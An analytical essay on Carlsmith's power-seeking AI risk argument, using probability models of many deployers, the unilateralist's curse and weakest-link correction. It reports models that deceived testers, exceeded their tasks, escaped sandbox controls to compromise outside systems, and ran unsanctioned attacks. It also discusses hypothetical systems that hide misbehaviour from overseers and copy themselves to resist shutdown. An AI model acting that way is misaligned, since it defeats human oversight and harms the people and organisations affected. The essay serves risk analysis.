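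Carlsmith doesn't argue for his own view of the priority, but two points give it some support. The farmers could agree on quotas, but the agreement would achieve little if their systems ignored it whenever nobody was checking. Commercial pressure also works best on faults that customers notice, and Carlsmith mainly worries about systems that seem useful and well behaved until after deployment. These points suggest that single-single alignment is necessary and that companies may not achieve it unaided, but Critch could accept both claims and still say that single-single alignment isn't enough.

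This choice of scope restricts what counts as misalignment but does not limit the number of organisations. If five hundred companies each fail to align their own system, all five hundred failures are of the kind Carlsmith studies. His argument does not cover a catastrophe among systems that all behave as their designers intended. The phrase "set of designers" also leaves it unclear whose intentions determine whether a system is misaligned when its designers want different things from it. Carlsmith deliberately leaves the notion of intended behaviour vague, and the difficulty does not arise in section 5.2 because he treats the decision-makers there as unified.

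### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. This is evidence of misaligned behaviour, but it doesn't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was an APS system or would have sought power after release, as Carlsmith's stipulation requires. OpenAI nevertheless faced the same kind of choice about whether to deploy.

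Most parts of the decision model are easy to identify in OpenAI's choice to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The benefits of deployment were large. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new model was to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Poor results on alignment tests presumably raised the company's estimate of *m*. Its potential losses included further damage to its reputation, after a series of incidents in which its AI agents had targeted outside organisations.

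OpenAI also had a good alternative. It said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failures, so it was only postponing much of the benefit. Seven weeks later, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a successor. A seven-week delay is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving industry, but the case provides little evidence of what the company would do if caution meant falling a year behind.

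The formula would have fitted the opposite decision just as well. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the newer model, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra. As Jackson recounts, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. One can explain the two decisions by supposing that OpenAI saw a lower *m*, a smaller loss or a worse alternative when it released GPT-6 Astra. Unless someone measures these separately, the formula can organise the possible reasons for a decision but can't predict it.

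Jackson approves of the decision but objects to OpenAI making it, since a private company has strong financial reasons to release its best model and its rivals may be less restrained. In terms of the formula, a company may count only its own loss, whereas a regulator would count everyone's. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is weak evidence against this worry, because with the illustrative numbers, deployment is the wrong choice under either count when *m* is above 10%. The two counts give different answers only when *m* is between 1% and 10%. A company that withholds a model with bad test results might still release one with mildly troubling results, and outsiders have most to lose from leaving the choice to the company in the second case.

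Treating OpenAI as a single decision-maker gives the correct outcome but leaves out how the company reached it. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the decision to shelve the model to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. For those concerns to matter, the researchers had to speak up and people with authority over the launch had to listen. A company with the same test results but a weaker safety team might have launched the model.

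Deployment also involved several decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company can therefore let its own staff use a model that it withholds from the public, or withhold it from both. After several incidents with a model built for long-running tasks, OpenAI paused even its internal deployment and rebuilt the safeguards around it.

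Keeping a system in the laboratory also has risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because of this kind of unintentional deployment, holding a system back may have a negative expected value. In the illustrative figures, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 through an escape would make that value −10, before counting any benefit from further work on the system.

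The same OpenAI document distinguishes between model developers, inference providers (which host and run models), deployers (which offer them to end users) and the users themselves. Carlsmith's model has a single decision-maker for all of these roles. That works reasonably well for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear, because OpenAI is both developer and deployer. It works less well when another company builds a product on the model, because estimating *m* accurately then requires both the developer's test results and the deployer's knowledge of how people will use the system. A developer that withholds a model decides for every possible deployer, whereas releasing it leaves each deployer to decide whether to deploy it.

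## How more deployers change the chance of a failure

Carlsmith first describes one organisation's choice, then considers what changes when many organisations face it. He expects the risk to rise with the number of actors, for four reasons: small risks add up over many deployments, some actors are less careful than others, the less careful may build powerful systems sooner, and their progress puts pressure on everybody else. He gives no formula for these effects and doesn't say how many actors he has in mind.

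### Small risks and uneven caution

A deployment with a 1% chance of a serious failure may look acceptable to the people who make it. If there are 50 such deployments and they fail independently, the chance of at least one serious failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. That chance is the same whether fifty companies deploy one system each or one company deploys fifty, so it depends on the number of deployments and less directly on the number of actors. More actors will probably make more deployments. They may also learn more slowly, because one company can stop after its first bad incident, while fifty companies have to hear about each other's incidents and take them seriously.

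Carlsmith expects some actors to be less cautious than others. Some will be overconfident about their systems, and others will dismiss the harm a misaligned system would do. Some will tolerate more risk, care more about profit or power, have more to gain from a particular use of AI, or work where regulation, liability and market pressure are weak. He also thinks a few might knowingly accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death or permanent loss of power, since people have risked their lives for military victory, glory, political causes and scientific discovery.

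A larger group will usually contain a more extreme member. The tallest of a hundred people is usually taller than the tallest of five, even if both groups have the same average height. Similarly, having more AI developers could mean that the least careful one is more reckless than before, even if the average developer is just as careful.

### Faster rivals and pressure on the careful

A laboratory that spends time and money on alignment has less of both for making its systems more capable, so Carlsmith thinks that actors who take more risks might advance faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same worry, that people willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence. The advantage of taking risks is clearest when laboratories are otherwise equal, but Carlsmith notes that more socially responsible laboratories may also have better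 access to resources and talent. For example, a laboratory with 200 researchers that assigns 50 of them to safety still has 150 working on capabilities, more than a reckless rival with 100 researchers in total.

If reckless actors pull ahead and careful ones keep their standards, the most powerful systems may gradually end up with the least careful actors. If the careful actors instead cut back on safety to keep up, their rivals face closer competition and have a reason to take even more risk. This can continue until every competitor has either accepted more risk or left the race.

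A careful company may also deploy a system that fails its own standards because it expects a competitor to deploy something worse. This reasoning is sound only if the company's system replaces the competitor's. Suppose the company's system has a 12% chance of being misaligned and the competitor's has a 20% chance. If customers use the company's system instead of the competitor's, the risk falls from 20% to 12%. If both are used and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.88 × 0.80, or about 30%.

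People who deploy AI systems without building them also face this pressure. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, plan military campaigns and win elections for whoever uses them, but they would take power for themselves if they got the chance. Some people would use them anyway. Those who refused would lose elections and fall behind their business and military rivals, which would give them more and more reason to use the chimpanzees too.

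*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence for this kind of pressure. Participants chose between safe and unsafe steps in a race of uncertain length. An unsafe step paid more immediately and moved the participant forward faster, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe step. The setback affected only the participant who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their mistakes would hurt everyone.

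Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which three laboratories each gain from arriving first, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake. With Gan's figures, they finish the dangerous period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen for their joint benefit, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the laboratories' sensitivity to competition until they raced at the assumed speed, so these results are not forecasts. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common limit would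 bring.

Competition can also encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can get ahead of the world's progress on safety. In one pattern it examines, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the firm behind always races. The threat that both will race in future can give them a reason to hold back now. Such a threat is probably easier to sustain between two firms that can watch each other than among fifty, some of which may be unknown to the rest.

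Carlsmith is cautious about such arguments, and distinguishes game theory from "the concrete mess of social and political reality". Drug companies compete hard and gain a great deal from being first, yet they have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces have set a high minimum standard. If a company cannot sell a drug without passing the required trials, its own attitude to risk matters much less. Carlsmith leaves open whether AI will have comparable safeguards. They would have to bind the least careful actors, wherever those actors are, because raising standards at careful companies would do little about the rest.

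### Three companies with different estimates

The example of a single deployer extends to three companies. Each has the same illustrative benefit of 100 and loss of 1,000 as before, so each breaks even at a 10% chance of misalignment. They have built similar systems by similar methods but disagree about how likely misalignment is.

| Estimated chance of misalignment | Expected value of deploying | Decision |
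|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Deploy |
| 12% | −20 | Hold back |
| 20% | −100 | Hold back |
| Average: 12.3% | −23 | Hold back |

Two of the three companies think deployment is a mistake, and so would a single company that held their average view. But the company at 5% deploys its system anyway, because it doesn't need the others' permission. Directors of a single company who disagree can vote or give each director a veto. Separate companies may each launch unless a law or an agreement prevents it.

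If all three companies are equally well informed, the lowest of their estimates is more likely to be too low than too high, and whether anyone deploys depends on that lowest estimate. But the most optimistic company may be right because it ran better tests, in which case the average gives too much weight to the other two.

Adding companies raises the chance of a failure even if the new ones are no more optimistic than the existing ones. If each company independently has a 20% chance of making an estimate below the break-even point, the chance that at least one does so is 49% with three companies and 89% with ten.

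### The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse

In a footnote to his list of differences between actors, Carlsmith suggests an analogy with the "winner's curse", a term from the study of auctions. Suppose ten people bid for a jar of coins worth £100, and each bids what they think it contains. Their guesses may be accurate on average, but the highest is probably above £100. The highest bidder wins and so tends to overpay, and the overpayment tends to grow with the number of bidders.

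*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem for groups in which any member can act for everyone. In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all twenty. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse* and shows that it can arise even if every nation cares only about the common good.

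Their model is short. An action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action would do harm. Each of *N* agents estimates that value with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, one agent will wrongly approve a harmful action with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of them does so is:

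*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If an action has a true value of −1, and agents' estimates of that value have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead rises to about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty, even though each agent is no more likely to make the mistake than before.

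The same arithmetic applies in reverse when an action needs the agreement of everyone in a group. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group passes up too many good actions. A rule that let any AI company veto every other company's releases would protect people from the optimist at 5%, but it would also block a safe and valuable system whenever one company misjudged it.

The three AI companies fit the model only in part, because they count their own profits and losses rather than the common good. They are more like bidders at an auction, except that most of the harm from a mistake falls on other people. Carlsmith's list of differences is also broader than either curse, because it includes overconfidence, which is an error of judgement, but also a taste for risk and indifference to other people, which are not. If the company at 12% faced a private loss of only 500, perhaps because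 it operated where courts rarely awarded damages, it would value deployment at 100 − 0.12 × 500 = 40 and go ahead. Sharing test results might persuade the overconfident company to stop, but it would not stop this one, which already accepts the 12%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents counter the unilateralist's curse by sharing their evidence, voting, deferring to an institution, or requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before acting alone. In a version of their model where good and bad actions are equally common, each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four.

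*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* extends the last remedy, using a model of jury voting that Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998. When several scientists could each publish a possibly dangerous discovery, one scientist's decision makes a difference only if all the others stay silent. Their silence suggests that they think publication would be harmful, so the scientist should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, silence no longer reveals what anybody thinks, and the scientist loses this reason to stay silent. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression of publication to publish only some of the time.

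In one case in the post, 15 scientists each form an impression that is correct 75% of the time, and they regard wrongful publication and wrongful silence as equally bad. If they all acted on their impressions, somebody would publish a harmful paper almost 99% of the time. In the model's solution, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%, which reduces the chance that a harmful paper comes out to about 43%. A majority vote would do far better, with an error rate below 2%.

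AI companies could reason in the same way. The company at 5% might notice that two competent rivals have similar systems and have not released them, and take this as evidence of danger. But it would have to know that the rivals had finished their systems and were holding them back for safety reasons, and companies in a race have reasons to hide this. The post also cites evidence that firms bidding in federal auctions behave as if they understand the winner's curse. A firm that overpays at an auction bears the whole loss, so it has more reason to learn from its mistake than an AI company that bears a tenth of the loss from a failure. The AI company also may not get a second chance if the failure is severe enough.

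### The chance of at least one failure

When actors differ, each needs a separate probability. If *p*₁ is the chance that the first actor causes a failure, *p*₂ the chance for the second, and so on up to the last of *N* actors, and if their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Carlsmith doesn't calculate his 65% for the high-impact failures premise from a number of actors, and very different numbers of actors could give the same figure. In the table, each actor's chance covers both deploying a misaligned system and the damage that follows, and new actors have the same chance as existing ones.

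| Number of actors | Chance of failure for each | Chance of at least one failure | After one more actor joins | After five more join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 69% | 79% |
| 52 | 2% | 65% | 66% | 68% |

A reader who accepts the 65% figure therefore can't tell how much to adjust it when the number of actors changes. A second project would make the outlook much worse if Carlsmith was picturing one dominant project, but another company would hardly matter if he was picturing 52. The two cases also call for different kinds of prevention. If 52 companies each had a 2% chance of causing such a failure, each could truthfully tell an inspector that it was 98% likely to avoid one.

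A reader would need to know how many laboratories there are and how the danger depends on that number. Gan states the number and treats two possibilities separately. In the first, the industry-wide danger at a given pace of research stays the same however many laboratories share the work. Each laboratory then races harder as others join, because it bears a smaller share of the danger that its own speed adds. In the second, each laboratory brings its own fixed danger. Laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. The table of actors above corresponds to the second possibility, with no change in pace.

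The formula also assumes that one actor's failure is enough to make the premise true, but the premise concerns the total damage from all systems. If passing $1 trillion took failures by three out of ten actors, each would need a failure chance of about 31%, instead of 10%, to keep the overall chance at 65%. A single careless actor matters less as the number of failures needed to reach that total rises.

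The assumption that failures are independent is for illustration, and it is doubtful because the ease of alignment affects everyone's systems together. Carlsmith therefore limits his argument about the number of deployers to cases where safety still requires a fair amount of caution and responsibility.

Correlation between actors' failures changes the chance that at least one of them fails, even when each actor's own risk stays the same. Suppose ten companies use the same alignment method, which has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, no company fails. If it is flawed, each company has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. Each company's overall risk is then 10%, and the chance of at least one failure is about 45%, compared with 65% if each company had an independent 10% risk. The chance of five or more failures is 1.6%, compared with about 0.16%. Common methods may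 therefore make the high-impact failures premise less likely while making it harder to contain the failures that do occur.

### One reason behind two probabilities

Carlsmith uses differences between actors to support two of his estimates. When he explains the 40% for alignment difficulty, he says that variations in caution and social responsibility can make people too willing to deploy systems they know may be misaligned. When he explains the 65% for high-impact failures, he again cites many actors with "widely varying degrees of caution and social responsibility", and expects the less responsible to start using APS systems and put pressure on the rest. Because he multiplies the two estimates, he may be counting these differences twice.

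The same fact can correctly count toward both probabilities. Ice on a road makes a car more likely to skid and a skidding car more likely to hit something, so an estimate of the chance of a skid followed by a collision should include the ice at both steps. Uneven caution can likewise make an unsafe system attractive to someone and also make it more likely that someone uses it.

When nobody knows how careless the actors are, leaving the fact out of the second estimate would be the error. Assume a 50% chance that the field contains several reckless developers. If it does, premise 3 has a 60% chance of being true, and the high-impact failures premise has an 80% chance given premise 3. If it doesn't, both figures are 20%. The overall chance of premise 3 is then:

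0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%

If premise 3 does turn out to be true, that is evidence of reckless developers, and their probability rises from 50% to 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%. The chance of high-impact failures, given premise 3, is:

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

These invented inputs reproduce both of Carlsmith's figures, which correctly multiply to 26%. Someone who kept the probability of reckless developers at 50% would get 50% for the second step and a product of 20%. Carlsmith warns of this tendency to treat premises as less closely related than they are.

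Carlsmith may still have counted the same consideration twice in reaching the 65%. He first says that the earlier premises raise the probability a lot, because they imply that people are building systems that some find tempting. He then adds that some actors are much less responsible than others. These points overlap, because a dangerous system tempts only some people partly because some are less responsible than others. If he raised his estimate once for the temptation and again by the full amount for the irresponsible actors, the 65% is too high. He doesn't break the figure down, so readers can't tell from his explanation whether he did this.

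The limited evidence points more towards the opposite error, a product that is too low. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a collection of responses requested by Open Philanthropy, includes one by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel's probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, a surprise to Garfinkel, who had expected something closer to a couple of percent and thought the large number of steps might have lowered the result. This is one person's experience and concerns the whole chain of premises, but someone who was mainly counting the same dangers twice would be more likely to find the product surprisingly high.

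### Carbon emitters and AI developers

Climate change is Carlsmith's main example of many actors failing to deal with a known danger. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The highest levels of government began paying attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still growing. He blames this partly on the number of actors, some of whom deny the problem, and partly on the harm that emitters cause but don't bear. He also cites climate change when he explains his 65% estimate, as a reason for pessimism about international coordination.

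An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, objects that the comparison is misleading because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. Almost anyone can burn fuel, but training a frontier AI system takes expensive chips and rare expertise, and a government can find a few large data centres more easily than a billion cars. Carlsmith accepts that the two problems differ in many ways and mentions that harm from AI may be more direct and easier to trace to whoever caused it, but he does not list the number of actors as a difference.

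Figures from 2026 support the engineer. Gan's calculations assume three frontier companies, but six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The list is only a rough guide to who is near the frontier, because Nvidia mainly makes chips and Chinese developers are not included. Many more organisations are trying to build general AI than are close to doing so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

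The objection is strongest against the claim that coordination will fail. Six companies can meet in one room, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI firms backed a call to slow down. The objection is weaker against Carlsmith's point about harms that fall on other people, which would hold even with only one developer. A small group can also be dangerous, since six independent actors, each with a 16% chance of failure, would be enough to produce the 65% chance of at least one failure.

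Fewer organizations can build a system than can use one. Developers sell access to their models, and some publish the models, so a company that could not train an APS system might still deploy one. If the number of builders also grows, as Carlsmith expects, the engineer's comparison may be accurate for the first few years after APS systems become possible but less accurate later.

AI failures also differ from carbon emissions in how much harm one actor can do, so having only a few developers is less reassuring. If one of twenty equal emitters ignores a climate agreement, the other nineteen still deliver 95% of the planned cut, but a single AI developer that ignores a safety agreement might cause the whole failure. AI resembles carbon emissions in this respect only when the harm comes from many systems, none of which could cause it alone.

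Releasing sulphate particles to cool the planet is a closer comparison for cases where one actor is enough to cause a failure. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations with the technology, which is already enough for the unilateralist's curse to apply. Armstrong (2016), an Oxford researcher who accepted their argument, points out that most cities could probably afford such a project. With that many possible actors, he writes, someone will almost certainly start, even if most of the world thinks it a terrible idea. If only three companies can afford to build and run an AI system, they might be able to reach an agreement. If the price falls until any city could run one, that agreement will no longer cover most of the people who could deploy it.

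## Who corrects a failure once it has happened

An agreement that covers only some of the people who can deploy AI systems may fail, and somebody then has to deal with the result. In chapter 6, Carlsmith asks whether humans would stop deployed systems that seek power in unintended ways. He thinks they might well, but doesn't consider it guaranteed. This discussion provides most of the support for the 40% probability he gives the disempowerment premise. That leaves a 60% chance that humanity avoids permanent disempowerment, given the first four premises.

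### The people missing from the definition

Carlsmith defines correction without specifying who notices a failure or who stops it. He writes that misaligned behaviour "may well be noticed" and the system "prevented from gaining/maintaining the power it seeks". A definition can reasonably leave this open, since different people would deal with different failures. But the people who notice a failure may not be able to stop it. For example, a bank could spot strange payments from an AI system's account and have no control over the computers the system runs on.

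Elsewhere he does name the people or groups who act, and they vary a good deal in size.

| Agent | What the agent does | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| "A lab" | Notices that a system tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shuts it down | One actor |
| "Humans" | Contain and correct failures of growing severity | Unclear; one company's success might count |
| "More cautious actors" | Fall behind rivals who take more risk | Many separate actors |
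| "Humanity" | Makes "corrective efforts" that may or may not be enough | All actors as one |
| "We" | "Get our act together" and correct the problem | All actors as one |
| "The world" | "Gets its act together" after a trillion dollars of damage | All actors as one |

In the report's easiest case, a single laboratory notices the problem and has the power to end it. For the worst failures, the report usually describes humanity or the world as making the correction. This is partly realistic, because a large failure takes more people to fix, but unlike a laboratory, the world has no managers who can order a shutdown.

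### Containing one system and preventing the next

To correct a failure, people have to contain the system that is already seeking power, by finding it and cutting off its access to money, computers and helpers. They also have to stop anyone, including the original developer, from deploying another system with the same fault. Carlsmith mentions both tasks in half a sentence of section 6.4, where he hopes that we can "correct the problem, and ... prevent it from re-arising", but his definition of correction covers only containment. Most of the responses he then lists, such as laws, international agreements and new safety standards, mainly help prevent the next failure. His 60% probability of successful correction has to include success at both tasks.

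In the example of the shared house, any one of the five residents can fetch the dog after it gets out, but keeping it in afterwards requires all five to shut the gate.

One capable actor may likewise be enough to contain an AI system. A company that runs the system on its own servers can switch it off without asking its rivals. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI needed nobody else's consent to pause, but this didn't stop anyone else from training models.

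Correcting a failure takes several capabilities at once, and these may be split among different actors. The developer may understand how the system behaves, while another company hosts it and only the police have the authority to seize the computers, so all three have to cooperate. Some people may also protect the system. Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems might eventually operate in the open, supported or tolerated by some humans, and that they could pay or persuade people to help them. If a system earns a government a lot of money, that government may prevent other countries from switching it off, however skilled their engineers are.

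A failure also gets harder to contain once a system has spread, because any copy left running could spread again. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many back-up copies that humans could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. One actor could not do that, and very few people would want to. He allows that humans might share power with the system rather than accept that damage, though he doubts that such an arrangement would last. A single actor therefore has the best chance of containing a failure at the start, so it is important to notice the problem early.

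People may also have no reason to act against a system until it is too late. In Christiano's scenario, systems behave well while doing so serves their goals, then stop cooperating once a few others fail. A response team that could contain one system might then face a hundred in the same week.

Prevention depends on more people from the beginning. Suppose ten companies can each build a system with a particular fault. If nine give up the design and the tenth carries on, the danger remains. Prevention may still work despite an occasional lapse, because somebody might contain the tenth company's system, or it might be too weak to threaten anyone beyond its users. So prevention requires nearly all the companies to give up the design, and exactly how many depends on how dangerous one more deployment would be.

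Sometimes one actor can do part of this work for others. A government can replace thousands of separate decisions with one law by banning a type of system throughout its territory, if it can enforce the ban. A country that controls the supply of advanced chips can limit what developers elsewhere can build. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies partly on a gentler method, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. His evidence is his own experience, and his company has an interest in the claim. Even if he is right, the method works best on companies that want the same researchers,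 and the least careful developer may not be one of them.

A single actor might manage both tasks after what Carlsmith calls a *concentrated take-off*, a jump in AI capability that leaves one group with far more powerful AI than anyone else. That group could contain other people's systems and perhaps prevent new ones. But if its own system failed, nobody else would have comparable means to stop it. Carlsmith says a concentrated take-off would affect the risk, but he doesn't assume one will happen.

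### Weakest-link and best-shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer named two rules that fit this distinction well. He was writing about public goods, meaning things that benefit a whole community whoever provides them. As Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explains, economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Under his *weakest-link* rule, it is the smallest contribution, and under his *best-shot* rule, it is the largest. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the contributions of *n* people, the amount *X* under each rule is:

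Sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

Weakest-link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Best-shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

If each person can only succeed or fail, the weakest-link rule requires everyone to succeed, and the best-shot rule requires only one success. Carlsmith does not use these rules, but a reader can use them to ask what his 60% would require of separate actors.

Suppose ten actors each have the same independent chance *s* of success. If all ten must succeed, *s*¹⁰ = 0.60, so *s* is about 95%. If one success is enough, 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰ = 0.60, so *s* is about 9%. The same 60% could therefore come from ten highly reliable actors or from ten that nearly always fail.

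Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extremes and studies the "weaker-link" and "better-shot" situations between them. With ten actors, one simple way to model these intermediate cases is to vary how many have to succeed.

| How many of the ten must succeed | Chance of success each needs, for 60% overall |
|---|---|
| All ten | 95% |
| At least nine | 86% |
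| At least six | 59% |
| At least one | 9% |

Allowing one lapse lowers the standard from 95% to 86%. A good way to contain occasional failures therefore also makes prevention easier, since prevention no longer has to work every time.

If there were fifty actors instead of ten, with the same individual chances as before, the chance that all of them succeed would fall from 60% to about 8%, while the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 60% to about 99%. Carlsmith expects the number of builders to grow, which is therefore bad for prevention but could help with containment if the new actors bring their own skills and ideas. It would help much less if they all used the same monitoring tools, because a system that fooled one of them would probably fool the rest.

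Noticing a failure is mostly a best-shot task. Carlsmith expects governments, companies, laboratories, banks and computing centres to have ways of monitoring AI systems, and one alert observer could be enough if somebody with the power to act believes the warning. Containing a system on known computers is also close to best-shot, but removing one that has copied itself widely is closer to weakest-link. Preventing new deployments is a weaker-link task, where most lapses matter but a few may be survivable.

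Containment also has to become more reliable as the number of dangerous systems grows. Suppose that a capable actor contains each dangerous system 90% of the time, and that any failure to contain one leads to disempowerment. With five such systems, the chance of containing them all is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, close to Carlsmith's 60%. With twenty, it is about 12%. To keep the overall chance at 60% with twenty systems, the actor would have to contain each one about 97.5% of the time. The assumption that a single failure always leads to disempowerment is harsh, but the example shows why good containment is no substitute for having fewer dangerous systems to contain.

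Some of the 60% could come from limits on the misaligned systems rather than from human effort. The systems might not be capable enough to take over, or they might obstruct one another. If there were a 20% chance of this, and humans succeeded half the time in the remaining cases, the total would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60%. For humans to succeed half the time, ten actors would each need about a 93% chance of success if all of them had to succeed, or about 7% if one success was enough, so the gap between the two rules hardly changes.

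People may also behave differently under the two rules. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding, meaning reliance on other people's contributions, to be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. A person who contributes less than everyone else under the weakest-link rule lowers the total for all of them, whereas under the best-shot rule there is little point in contributing if somebody else will contribute more. Their experiments, in which participants made their choices in turn, strongly confirmed this prediction.

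This finding is a warning for containment. Five residents who all know that one person is enough to fetch the dog may each wait for another to go. A company that would have to close a profitable data centre has a similar reason to wait for a rival or a government to act. The finding looks more hopeful for prevention, but it assumes that people who don't contribute gain only the effort they save. AI developers under competitive pressure can also win customers by deploying when others refrain, a temptation that the basic weakest-link case leaves out.

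### Warning shots and the first chance to respond

People will probably have opportunities to respond before anything very bad happens. Carlsmith expects that if practical PS-alignment is a problem, weaker systems will show signs of it, because they are worse at predicting which attempts to gain power humans will detect. Researchers may also deliberately provoke such behaviour in environments they are confident they can control. One laboratory can usually contain a weak system, so these warning shots are useful mainly for what everyone else learns from them. Carlsmith would prefer them to come early, when they are easier to control and leave more time for research.

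Carlsmith thinks some people are overoptimistic in expecting these warnings to be enough if progress is gradual, and he gives three reasons. He quotes Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that with gradual progress people would notice a real problem well before it became catastrophic, and would presumably not keep building systems that failed in the same horrible way.

Carlsmith first argues that people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. They may also fix the behaviour they can see and leave its cause in place. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting what humans will notice, so warning shots may become rarer even if alignment has not improved. The developer may then conclude that the earlier problem is solved, or that the system misbehaved only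 because it lacked intelligence. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the period of obvious misbehaviour could be very short, because a system that understands the benefits of power may soon also understand how to avoid getting caught.

These two problems would exist even if there were only one AI developer. The third arises when there are many, because the less cautious actors may push ahead even after a warning. Carlsmith finds it plausible that "basically all of the reasonably cautious and socially-responsible actors" will eventually know that existing systems are prone to seek power in realistic circumstances. He does not expect their knowledge to prevent other people from using those systems. This fits the weakest-link rule, since better information among the careful actors does not stop the careless ones.

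In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI safety described recent misbehaviour by AI models as a "warning shot to us all" and called on the leading laboratories to work together on slowing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). That same month, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Hirshleifer describes weakest-link situations as ones where each person has a veto over the total, and Bessent in effect gives China such a veto. He may be wrong about what China would do, and slowing down is not the same as pausing. But his answer fits Carlsmith's third reason, with countries in place of companies, because a government can accept that a technology is dangerous and still refuse to stop alone.

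The high-impact failures premise also depends on the response to warning shots, because it requires, in Carlsmith's words, "that we haven't responded to those adequately". People therefore have two chances to respond, one before the damage passes $1 trillion and one after, and the estimate for the second has to account for failure at the first.

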